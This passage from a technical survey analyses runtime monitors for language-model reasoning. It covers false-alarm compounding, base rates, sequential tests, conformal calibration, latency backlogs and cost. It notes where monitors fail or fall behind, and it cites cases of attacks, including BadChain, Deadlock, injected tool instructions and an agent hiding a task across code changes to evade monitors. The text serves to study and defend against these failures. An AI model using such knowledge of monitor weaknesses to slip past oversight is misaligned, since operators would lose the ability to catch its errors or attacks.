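Now add a monitor that detects a faulty state with probability d and raises a false alarm in a sound one with probability f. Let p be the chance that feedback repairs a faulty trace, and r the chance that a sound trace survives unnecessary feedback. The probabilities of being sound at the next step become

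a = (1 − f)(1 − δ) + f·r, starting from a sound state

b = d·p + (1 − d)·γ, starting from a faulty state

The long-run probability is then b / (1 − a + b), which is higher than before only if b / (1 − a) is greater than γ / δ.

Suppose that δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.5, so that an unmonitored trace is sound 91% of the time. A monitor detects 80% of faulty states, and its feedback repairs 90% of those. If it raises false alarms in 2% of sound states and the trace stays sound after 90% of them, the trace is sound 94% of the time. If it raises false alarms in 10% of sound states and the trace stays sound after only half of them, that falls to 90%. The monitor detects the same share of faulty states in both cases, but in the second the trace is sound less often than it would be without a monitor.

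Bhat and colleagues estimated that γ was zero for two rules in the telecom tests. The agent never recovered from a violation by itself, and the verifiers made no mistakes, so feedback could only help. In mathematical reasoning, however, the model often recovers by itself, and a language model checks steps less reliably than a program does.

A monitor could also adapt its response to the trace. Chen and colleagues trained a 4B model to read the text of a partial trace and estimate where the mistake is and how likely the reasoning model is to recover. If the estimated chance of recovery is at least 60%, their system lets the model continue. Otherwise it cuts the trace before the mistake and restarts, and if the chance is 10% or less, it also makes the new attempt more random or asks for a fresh derivation. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 4.6 points for an 8B model and 1.5 for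 a 20B model, but fell by 1.4 for a 120B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that restarts sometimes disrupt a strong model when it is close to the correct answer.

Halting the model makes most sense when letting it continue would do serious harm, as with a deliberate attack or an irreversible action. For an accidental calculation error, the monitor could delay its alarm for a few steps and withdraw it if the model corrects the error. The Reasoning Safety Monitor can't currently do this, because its instructions limit it to judging the current step and it stops the model before the next one appears.

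## Turning step scores into an alarm

An alarm concerns the whole trace, but a monitor that checks every step has a chance to raise a false one at each of them. Suppose it wrongly flags a share p of sound steps, makes these mistakes independently, and raises the alarm at the first flag. It stays silent through a sound trace of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of a false alarm is

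1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the average trace lengths that Belkhiter and colleagues measured for the 14B DeepSeek model.

| Benchmark | Steps per trace | False alarms if p is 1% | Value of p that gives 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14 | 13% | 0.37% |
| MATH500 | 95 | 62% | 0.054% |
| AIME | 469 | 99% | 0.011% |

For 95 steps, the value in the last column comes from solving 1 − (1 − p)⁹⁵ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.95^(1/95) ≈ 0.00054. The monitor can therefore flag only about one sound step in 1,850. A classifier that correctly passes 99% of sound steps would interrupt nearly every sound AIME trace.

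False flags on different steps are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, for any pattern of dependence, the false-alarm rate for a whole trace lies between p and np, capped at 100%, where p is the false-flag rate per step and n is the number of steps. With p at 1% and 95 steps, the rate can be anywhere from 1% to 95%. It is 1% if all the false flags fall in the same 1% of traces, and 95% if no trace has more than one.

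Some clustering of false flags is likely, since a monitor that misinterprets a problem will probably flag many steps in the trace. Suppose it flags 10% of the steps in one sound trace out of ten and none in the others. The average is still 1% per step, but only 10% of sound traces set off the alarm, compared with 62% if the flags were independent. Measuring how often the alarm will go off therefore requires a test on whole traces, because the rate can't be worked out from per-step accuracy.

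### False alarms on whole traces

The *trace-level false alarm rate* is the share of sound traces in which the monitor flags at least one step. Wang and colleagues measured it for their Reasoning Safety Monitor and for the process reward model Qwen2.5-PRM.

| Monitor | ProcessBench | BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | 2.07% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM | 3.63% | 41.09% |

Three other monitors in the same test flagged between 34% and 91% of sound traces.

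The published percentages are consistent with samples of 193 and 348 sound traces. If those were the sizes, the monitors raised four and seven false alarms on ProcessBench, a difference too small to show that either is better. On BIG-Bench Mistake they raised 20 and 143, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This may be because BIG-Bench Mistake includes logic puzzles, while the process reward model was built for mathematics.

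ProcessBench's worked solutions come from ordinary language models and are much shorter than a reasoning model's traces. If they averaged ten steps and false alarms were independent across steps, a false-alarm rate of 2.07% per solution would correspond to about 0.2% per step. The same monitor would then raise false alarms on 18% of sound 95-step traces and 62% of sound 469-step traces. Clustering of false alarms would lower these figures, but the published rates still can't be applied directly to long traces.

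### How many alarms are real

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if faulty traces are rare. Let b be the share of traces that are faulty, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its trace-level false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose one trace in 1,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 92% of faulty traces and raises false alarms on 2.07% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 traces, 100 are faulty and 92 of those set off the alarm. The other 99,900 produce about 2,068 false alarms. Only about 4% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer reads about 22 sound traces for every faulty one.

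| Faulty traces | Real alarms if f is 2.07% | Real alarms if f is 5.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 2% |

The Reasoning Safety Monitor correctly identified the first error in 92% of faulty traces. It may catch more faulty traces, since an alarm at the wrong step still stops the run. But even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.3% to 4.6%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

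The same monitor can therefore be useful for hard mathematics, where wrong answers are common, but raise too many false alarms when used to detect rare attacks. How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what an alarm triggers. An operator might accept 22 unnecessary second checks by another model for each attack caught, but not 22 cancelled answers.

### Rules for combining scores

Stopping at the first step whose score exceeds a threshold gives the fastest response, and it suits errors that appear in a single step, such as a wrong sum. This rule is also the most exposed to false alarms compounding across steps.

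Requiring several flags in a row sharply reduces false alarms if false flags are independent. With p at 1%, the chance of two consecutive false flags somewhere in 95 sound steps is only 0.9%, compared with 62% for a single flag. In the clustered example, the rate falls only from 10% to 5.8%, because false flags tend to fall on adjacent steps. The rule can also miss real errors, because a monitor that checks only the current step may flag a wrong sum once and then accept every later step that uses it correctly. TRACES can wait for five steps because its ratio is cumulative and tends to stay low once it has fallen.

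A running average smooths out isolated spikes, but it reacts more slowly as the trace grows. One step with the maximum error score moves the average by up to 7 percentage points after 14 steps, but by up to 0.2 after 469. Averaging just the latest steps avoids this slowdown, although the operator has to choose how many to include.

A sequential test weighs all the scores so far. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply one to the scores S₁, …, Sₜ that any checker gives an AI agent's steps. They compute

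Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

Here p₀ is the probability density of these scores among failed runs, and p₁ is their density among successful runs. A value of 10 means the scores are ten times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

In successful runs, Mₜ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game. Its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising the alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however long the run lasts. This solves the compounding problem if the two densities are known exactly.

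In practice they have to be estimated. Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step position to estimate g, the probability of success given the scores so far. If π is the overall share of successful runs, then

Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

For example, if 80% of runs succeed and g has fallen to 0.2, Mₜ is 4 × 4 = 16, below the threshold of 20 for a 5% rate. At g = 0.15, Mₜ is about 23, and the alarm sounds.

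Because errors in g can break the guarantee, Sadhuka and colleagues offer a second version. It records the highest Mₜ from each run in a separate set of successful runs and sets the threshold from those maxima. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent successful runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 1% requires 299 runs, and a limit of 0.1%, close to the rate needed in the base-rate example, requires about 3,000.

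### Conformal risk control

Calibrating on whole runs also works without a sequential test. Suppose a checker scores each step, giving higher scores to steps that look sound. The monitor raises the alarm at the first score below a threshold λ, so whether a trace triggers the alarm depends only on its lowest score.

To set λ, an operator collects n sound traces and counts how many would set off the alarm at each possible threshold. Conformal risk control chooses the highest λ for which

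(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. The added 1 treats the next, unseen trace as if it were certain to cause a false alarm.

With 199 sound traces and ε = 5%, the rule allows nine false alarms, since (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The operator sorts the traces by their lowest step score and sets λ to the tenth-lowest of these scores. When a new sound trace arrives, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The alarm goes off only if that score is among the bottom ten, which has a probability of 5%. This holds regardless of the number of steps, the correlation between them or the quality of the checker.

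*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, which here means slower to raise the alarm. The false alarm count meets this condition because lowering λ can only remove alarms. If the monitor can stop the model early, the model's accuracy does not meet the condition, because an extra stop may lose a correct answer or prevent a wrong one. The paper also shows that without this condition the loss can exceed its target by almost any amount.

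The other main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration traces and the new trace together would not change their joint probabilities. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model involved in the loss must stay fixed. A change of checker, a harder mix of questions or an attacker who chooses the input can invalidate the threshold.

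The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In a medical imaging example with a target of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues obtained an average loss of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so individual splits must often have exceeded the target.

The false-alarm rate is also an average over traces. Suppose that half the sound traces have 14 steps and half have 469, and that false flags are independent across steps. A threshold that gives a 5% rate overall would raise false alarms on about 0.3% of the short traces and 9.7% of the long ones. An operator who cares about hard questions should calibrate on them separately.

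### One threshold against the whole history

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether such a simple alarm can compete with a sequential test. They set a single threshold in two ways, one using conformal risk control and the other using a stricter bound that keeps the false alarm rate below the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. They compared both with the two versions of e-valuator, using the same scores and calibration data.

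| Dataset | What the monitor reads | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Step-by-step solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Conversations in which people try to get harmful replies | Llama Guard |
| FineHarm | Single replies, some of them harmful | A small Qwen model trained on this dataset |

In the MATH test, a solution counted as safe if its final answer was correct. Stopping a solution that would have recovered from an error therefore counted as a false alarm.

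Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. The e-valuator version with the fixed threshold 1/α exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Mistral solves only 26% of the problems, which leaves few successful runs for estimating the densities. The calibrated version stayed within its target.

No method caught the most failures on every dataset. On MATH, the e-valuators detected somewhat more wrong answers, but the single thresholds raised the alarm earlier, after about half the solution. The calibrated e-valuator caught the most harmful conversations in the Red Teaming data, while the single thresholds caught the most on FineHarm. The single thresholds may look faster partly because the study averages delay only over the failures that a monitor catches, which makes a method that also catches late, difficult ones look slower.

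Sadhuka and colleagues found e-valuator more powerful than a calibrated threshold on the raw scores, across six datasets and three agents. The results of Schirmer and colleagues suggest that this advantage depends on the task. A single threshold is a sensible starting point because it requires no extra model for each step, but it doesn't account for any drift in the scores as a trace gets longer.

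The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies on FineHarm, where the checker had trained on similar data, but fewer than 80% on the Red Teaming data. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the text-only process reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection of wrong answers fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm target of about 30%.

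An operator can instead limit missed failures by running the same calibration on faulty traces rather than sound ones, though this causes more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues say that e-valuators can't control missed failures, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses would control them.

### A bad step and a bad prefix

An alarm also depends on what the scores measure. The faulty check in the baker example was a bad step that the model corrected immediately. If the model had changed its answer instead, every later step could have followed correctly from a bad prefix.

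*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores steps and prefixes separately. A step is bad if it introduces incorrect or unsupported information, and a prefix is bad if the reasoning so far depends on such information. A prefix can become good again after a correction. In traces from an 8B model derived from DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% of steps and 27.6% of prefixes were bad, so errors often kept affecting the reasoning after the step that introduced them.

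This detector reads the model's activations, so it is not text-only. It scores the current step and uses that score to help estimate the state of the prefix. In the reported examples, the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several corrective steps. A monitor that acted on the prefix score could ignore an isolated spike, but it might also stop a model that had just repaired its mistake.

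The slow recovery may partly reflect how Lu and colleagues trained the detector. One term of the training objective penalises a prefix score for being below the step score, but not for being above it. They also filtered out traces with implausible changes of state, which may have removed some sudden recoveries.

Early errors were the hardest to find. For a Llama model, the step detector caught about a third of the bad steps in the first third of a trace and over 80% in the last third, with about the same precision. This matters for a live alarm because stopping early saves the most. The detector's final verdicts were right for about 78% of this model's traces, but an alarm that always sounded would have done almost as well, since roughly 73% of the model's answers were wrong.

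### Good rankings and late alarms

Researchers often judge detectors by how well they rank bad cases above good ones, without choosing a threshold. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its monitor reads the logged actions and results of AI agents, without access to their internals, and estimates whether a run will fail within the next three steps. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured the monitor's ranking with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They then set a threshold that kept the false alarm rate at or below 10% and looked at the first alert in each run.

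| Benchmark | AUPRC | Failed runs with any alert | Failed runs with an alert before the final few steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.900 | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.557 | 96.5% | 17.8% |

WebArena had the better ranking score but by far the worse alarm. The two benchmarks' AUPRC scores are not on the same scale, because a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, which was 36% on WebArena and 7% on TerminalBench. WebArena runs were also short, averaging 8.6 steps, and 92% of them failed, so a monitor could rank their prefixes well largely by detecting that a run was about to end.

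Gao found a similar gap with a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning it scored a random bad attempt above a random good one 92% of the time. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant for 10% false alarms gave 19–20% on the test data. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, so false alarms compound again, this time across attempts. Ten independent attempts with a 5% false alarm rate each give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

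Changing what the monitor predicts can produce earlier alerts. In a later version of the PrefixGuard study, which included more WebArena runs, Huang and colleagues compared two monitors, one trained to predict failure within three steps and the other to predict failure at any later point. "Lead" is the average share of a failed run that remains at the first alert, counting missed failures as zero.

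| Benchmark | Within three steps: failures caught, lead | At any point: failures caught, lead |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51%, 4% | 66%, 40% |
| τ²-bench | 100%, 17% | 88%, 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74%, 6% | 70%, 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96%, 22% | 88%, 62% |

The longer horizon gave much earlier alerts on all four benchmarks but missed more failures on three of them. The thresholds were set for a 10% false alarm rate, but rates on the test data ranged from 7% to 12%. Every test task also appeared in training, in other runs, so the monitor may have learned which tasks tend to fail. Operators should expect less warning on new kinds of task.

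## Keeping up with the model: delay and cost

Steps are a convenient unit for comparing alarms, but a live monitor must also keep up in real time. The model may already be writing the next step while the monitor judges the current one.

### Where the delay comes from

The delay between a mistake and the response to it has three parts:

D = (rᵢ − j)/v + J + A

The first part of the delay is the wait for the step to end. The mistake occurs at token j, the step ends at token rᵢ, and the model writes v tokens per second. J is the time the monitor takes to judge the step, and A is the time it takes to act.

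In a typical case reported by Belkhiter and colleagues, a 14B DeepSeek model working on MATH500 writes about 34 tokens per step at 28.6 tokens per second, so a step takes 1.2 seconds. If the model makes a mistake halfway through a step, the step ends 0.6 seconds later. GPT-4o-mini then takes about 0.85 seconds to label the step, long enough for the DeepSeek model to write another 24 tokens.

Intervening in a model's reasoning can take longer than monitoring it. When TRACES stops a model, it also forces an answer. For the 14B model on MATH500, with a threshold of 0.5, forcing the answer took 5.4 seconds on average, while running the classifier over the whole trace took about half a second.

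### Pausing the model or judging in parallel

The simplest arrangement is to pause the model after each step until the verdict arrives, so that it never builds on a step the monitor has not approved. If the model takes S seconds to write a step and the verdict takes J seconds to arrive, each step takes S + J seconds. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a step takes 2.05 seconds instead of 1.2, and a 95-step trace takes 195 seconds instead of 114.

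A parallel monitor checks the reasoning while the model keeps writing. This doesn't delay the model when the trace is sound, but if the monitor finds a violation, the system has to discard the text written during the check. The interwhen system of Bhat and colleagues works this way, except before tool calls that would change something. They report no added latency on traces without violations, although running a forked copy of the model requires spare computing capacity.

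Systems that filter a chatbot's visible output use a similar arrangement. *SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, so the reader sees only checked text. It checks whole sentences because checking every token requires too many calls and gives unstable decisions, especially in long reasoning, where evidence of harm builds up gradually. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) holds text back using fixed rules instead of a trained guard. This method enforces a narrow written policy exactly, but it can't handle paraphrase or context the way a trained guard can.

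A buffer lets a reasoning monitor hide a mistake from the reader, but the mistake stays in the model's context, where later steps can build on it. The monitor therefore has to remove or correct the faulty text as well as hide it.

### When the judge falls behind

Judging in parallel works well only if the judge keeps pace. At 28.6 tokens per second, a judge that needs 0.85 seconds finishes 0.35 seconds before the next step does. Now suppose that the model writes 100 tokens per second. A 34-token step takes 0.34 seconds, and the judge falls another 0.51 seconds behind at every step. If it handles one step at a time, its verdict on step k arrives this long after the step ends:

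J + (k − 1)(J − S)

For step 95 this is 0.85 + 94 × 0.51 = 48.8 seconds, including about 48 seconds in the queue. The model writes the whole trace in only 32 seconds. By then the judge has finished 37 steps, so it can't report an error in any later step before the reasoning ends.

Wang and colleagues state that the delay from their Reasoning Safety Monitor is bounded by the time the model takes to write one step. This holds if the monitor finishes judging every step before the model completes the next one, but keeping up on average is not enough. At 28.6 tokens per second, a ten-token equation takes only 0.35 seconds to write, so the 0.85-second judge falls half a second behind and can catch up only during longer steps. On AIME, where the average step is shorter, the judge's margin shrinks from 0.35 to 0.12 seconds. The monitor also rereads the whole prefix at each step, so the judging time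 J may rise as the trace grows, and the bound is most likely to fail late in a long trace.

An operator can prevent the backlog by judging several steps in parallel. The Reasoning Safety Monitor receives the text of earlier steps but not its own verdicts on them, so it could start on step 12 before finishing step 11. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, three overlapping calls would be enough. The delay after each step would then stay at 0.85 seconds, during which the model would write 85 more tokens, or two and a half steps.

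*Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses the same condition for StreamGuard, which checks output token by token, as a ratio of the guard's time per decision to the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token reaches the user. If it is above 1, the system can hold back unchecked text, but the user then sees new text at roughly the guard's pace. For a monitor that judges steps, the equivalent ratio is J/S, which in the examples above is 0.71 at 28.6 tokens per second and 2.5 at 100.

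### What pausing costs in practice

Belkhiter and colleagues found that BERT, a small classifier, took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per step, while GPT-4o-mini took 0.83 to 0.88 seconds. They also ran TRACES live on MATH500 with a threshold of zero, so that it labelled every step but never stopped the model. The difference from a normal run therefore comes from monitoring alone.

| Model | Tokens per second: normal, monitored | Fall in speed | Seconds per problem: normal, monitored | Seconds used by BERT |
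|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B DeepSeek | 43.0, 36.9 | 14% | 95.7, 106.3 | 1.4 |
| 14B DeepSeek | 28.6, 24.8 | 13% | 128.8, 151.2 | 1.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3, 15.4 | 11% | 296.5, 323.8 | 1.2 |

BERT accounts for only 4% to 14% of the added time. Belkhiter and colleagues attribute the rest to halting the model. Their program replaces the standard generation routine with a loop that requests one token at a time and checks the text after each one. For the 14B model, monitoring adds about 0.2 seconds per step, of which BERT uses 0.01. The figure for QwQ-32B is less certain because its monitored speed varied widely (standard deviation 5.6 tokens per second).

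Pausing the 14B model for such a fast classifier has little benefit, because if BERT ran in parallel, the model would generate less than one extra token before each classification.

Pausing adds more delay when the monitor asks the model for a trial answer, as DEER does. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested DEER on a 4B Qwen3 model. On GSM8K, DEER reduced the average trace from 1,414 tokens to 960, but total run time rose from 155.6 seconds to 230.3. The result depended on the model and the task. With an 8B DeepSeek model on the same benchmark, DEER reduced both tokens and time. SpecExit's own method avoids trial answers by reading a stopping signal from the internals of a small helper model, which a text-only monitor can't access.

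### Latency ratios below 1

Wang and colleagues report the delay added by the Reasoning Safety Monitor as a latency ratio, the run time with the monitor divided by the run time without it.

| Questions | Reasoning model | Latency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GSM8K problems | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 |
| BadChain attack: corrupted worked examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.04 |
| Preemptive answer attack: a wrong answer planted in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.66 |
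| OverThink attack: misleading text that prolongs the reasoning | 8B DeepSeek | 0.28 |
| Deadlock attack: crafted input that causes endless repetition | 8B DeepSeek | 0.01 |

The ratios under OverThink and Deadlock are low because the monitor ends runs that would otherwise go on for a long time. Under Deadlock, the unmonitored model ran for over 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than four.

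The 0.86 on ordinary questions probably comes from the monitor stopping some runs early, since it can't make the model write faster. Wang and colleagues also suggest this. If all runs would otherwise have taken equally long and monitoring took no time, a 14% saving would require stopping at least 14% of them, or 28% if the average stop came halfway through.

Many of these stops may have been justified, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash gets 24% of GSM8K problems wrong without a monitor. But the ratio combines the time saved on stopped runs with any time added to the others. Operators need separate timings for uninterrupted runs to know how long a customer will wait when the reasoning is sound.

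The BadChain result suggests that monitoring does add time. The monitor reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 0.5%, but the average run took 4% longer, so checking must have taken more time than the early stops saved.

The Deadlock figures also give a rough upper limit on J. The unmonitored model wrote about 8,190 tokens in 428 seconds, or 19 per second. With the monitor, it stopped after an average of 52 tokens, which would take 2.7 seconds at that rate. If the timings and token counts come from comparable runs, that leaves at most 1.3 seconds for judging. A judge near that limit could barely keep up with the 14B model in the earlier example if the model's steps were slightly longer, but it could not keep up with a model that writes 100 tokens per second.

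### The cost of re-reading the trace

Because the Reasoning Safety Monitor re-reads the whole prefix at every step, its reading adds up quickly. If each of T steps has n tokens, the judge reads n tokens at the first step, 2n at the second and so on, for a total of

n(1 + 2 + … + T) = nT(T + 1)/2

The table applies this to the 14B model's average traces. It leaves out the question and the monitor's instructions, which add a fixed number of tokens to every call.

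| Benchmark | Tokens in the trace | Tokens the judge reads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 512 | 3,800 | 7.5 |
| MATH500 | 3,230 | 155,000 | 48 |
| AIME | 13,000 | 3.1 million | 235 |

A trace twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor if the monitor rereads all the earlier steps each time a new one arrives, but only twice as much if it reads each step once. Written explanations add to the cost, but the Reasoning Safety Monitor leaves the explanation field blank when it finds no error.

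Caching removes most of the repeated work without changing what the judge reads. After processing the first 50 steps, the server stores the result, so the next request requires new processing only for step 51. The MATH500 trace would need 3,230 tokens of new processing instead of 155,000. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the trace would cost as much as 18,400 tokens at the normal price. This works only if each request begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, so the new step has to come at the end.

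A shorter window saves money even without a cache. A judge that sees only the latest ten steps reads about 31,000 tokens. It can still receive the question every time, but it can no longer detect that step 60 contradicts step 12. BERT goes furthest and reads only the current step.

But more context does not always improve a monitor's verdict. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they see less. It also cites Hills and colleagues, who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Such a record could let a reasoning monitor keep some memory of early steps without re-reading them, although neither finding concerns mathematical traces.

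An operator can also check less often. At interwhen's interval of 40 blank lines, a 95-step trace gets two checks, and the monitor reads about 4,100 tokens in total. But at 1.2 seconds per step, a mistake made just after one check goes unchecked for about 48 seconds, roughly as long as the backlog in the earlier example.

### Speed against accuracy

The fastest monitors perform an easier task than the slower ones. The table compares a small classifier, a process reward model and two prompted language models. SelfCheck, one of the prompted models, regenerates each step and compares the result with the original. The figures for BERT are times per step, while the others are latency ratios for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K.

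| Monitor | Type | Time | Accuracy | False alarms on sound traces: ProcessBench, BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT tagger | Small classifier | 0.01–0.02 s | Macro-F1 of 0.69–0.88 for three kinds of step | Doesn't look for errors |
| Qwen2.5-PRM | Process reward model | 1.07 | Finds 74.3% of first errors | 3.6%, 41.1% |
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | Prompted model | 0.86 | Finds 92.0% of first errors | 2.1%, 5.8% |
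| SelfCheck | Prompted model | 2.01 | Finds 33.1% of first errors | 59.1%, 53.5% |

SelfCheck doubles the run time but is the least accurate of the three error checkers, so more time on each step does not guarantee a better verdict. The Reasoning Safety Monitor appears to be faster and more accurate than the process reward model, but the speed comparison is weak. Stopped runs lower the monitor's run-time ratio, and Wang and colleagues list only their own monitor as running in parallel. A process reward model returns a score instead of a written verdict, so it may well need less time per step if it also runs in parallel.

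### A cheap first filter

A two-stage monitor tries to combine the speed of a small classifier with the accuracy of a large model. The first stage settles the easy steps and passes the rest to the second. Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per step, the second costs c₂, and the first settles a share a of the steps. The average cost is

c₁ + (1 − a)c₂

Putting a filter in front of a judge saves time or money on average only if the share of steps the filter settles is greater than c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the time or money the filter uses per step and c₂ is what the judge uses. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the same break-even point for sending questions to cheaper models first. If the filter takes 0.02 seconds and the judge takes 0.85, the filter has to settle more than 2.4% of steps to save time, though each step it passes on waits for the filter and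 then the judge. If the filter costs half as much as the judge, it has to settle more than half the steps to save money. The share it settles can fall after launch if the incoming questions change, so an operator has to keep measuring it.

A good filter could prevent the backlog at 100 tokens per second, on average. If a 0.02-second filter settles three-quarters of the steps and a 0.85-second judge reads the rest, the mean time per step is 0.23 seconds, less than the 0.34 seconds the model takes to write one. But difficult steps may come in groups, and five in a row would leave the monitor more than two and a half seconds behind.

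The first stage can be a set of fixed rules, but rules are less suitable for raising the alarm on their own. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard with 847 patterns on records of coding agents. The guard flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent broke its instructions, but more than three-quarters of these alerts came at harmless steps before the violation, and their timing was no better than chance. In a two-stage monitor, a flag at a harmless step would cause an unnecessary call to the judge but would not stop the run.

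The greater danger is that the filter wrongly clears a faulty step, because the judge then never reads it. If the filter sends the judge 90% of faulty steps and the judge recognises 92% of those, together they catch only 83%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from a misuse-detection system, which kept most of a language model's accuracy at little more than the cost of its first stage. But that first stage was a probe on the model's activations, and a text-only filter may not sort cases as well.

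*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how a text filter can fail. The filter passes a case to a second stage only if its score lies close to the decision boundary. On deliberately disguised inputs, the filter was often confident and wrong, so in one test only 6% of cases reached the second stage. Widening the margin around the boundary raised this to 55% and improved the F1 score by 33 points. If 55% of reasoning steps needed the second stage, the average judgement in the example above would take 0.49 seconds, and the monitor would again fall behind a model that writes 100 tokens per second.

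## How results on finished traces carry over to live use

A monitor's speed has to be measured in real time, but most accuracy figures come from traces the model had already finished. Some tools read the whole trace before judging any part of it, so they have information that a live monitor lacks. Some studies *replay* a stored trace, revealing it one step at a time, which is much closer to live use but doesn't suit every kind of monitor.

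### Tools that read the whole trace

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, present LCoT2Tree, which turns a finished trace into a tree. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, does most of the reading:

1. Condense the whole trace into a short sketch of its main reasoning steps.
2. Split the trace into "thoughts" at cue phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me verify".
3. Match each thought to one or more steps in the sketch.
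4. Decide whether each thought continues the one before it, explores an alternative, backtracks or verifies.
5. Build the tree. A thought that moves on to a later step of the sketch goes below the previous thought, and one that returns to the same or an earlier step starts a new branch.

Stages 2 and 4 could run live, but stage 1 needs the end of the trace, and stages 3 and 5 depend on stage 1. A live version would have to sketch an unfinished argument and redraw the tree whenever the plan changed.

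Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a tree whether the answer was correct. They used five reasoning models and four benchmarks, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. The classifier's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 77% across the models, compared with 67% to 72% for a classifier that used only the length of the trace. The trees helped most on MMLU-Pro, by 7 to 15 percentage points, and least on programming problems, by less than two. The shape of a trace therefore carries some information beyond its length, which the loop counts from TRACES had not established.

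The researchers also examined 100 wrong responses and found that both too much and too little branching were associated with failure. A live monitor could detect excessive branching as it happens. It could confirm a lack of branching only at the end, because the model might still go back and try another approach.

Needing the whole trace is no disadvantage when a classifier's task starts after the reasoning ends. Jiang and colleagues used their tree classifier to choose the best of ten finished answers to programming problems. For a 32B DeepSeek model, this gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.4% when a process reward model chose. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 52.6% and 50.9%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 65 and 57 problems, which would make the classifier's lead four problems for the DeepSeek model and one for QwQ-32B.

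*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes ReTrace, a tool for human readers. It splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace at every line break and has Gemini 2.5 Pro group the lines into up to four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, refining and verifying it, and giving the final answer. Readers can explore the phases and their summaries as nested blocks or along a timeline.

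In a study with 18 participants, people summarised the model's strategy better with either display than with the raw text (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1.0). They were no better at judging whether the answer was correct, probably because the questions were easy. They got 17 of 18 judgements right with the raw text, and 17 and 16 with the two displays. Felder and colleagues leave a real-time version to future work.

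### A label that changes with hindsight

One of the ReTrace examples contains a step that a live monitor would probably label differently. Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much, and the question is how much more she needs. The model finds the answer, $5, rechecks the sums and writes, "I think that's it."

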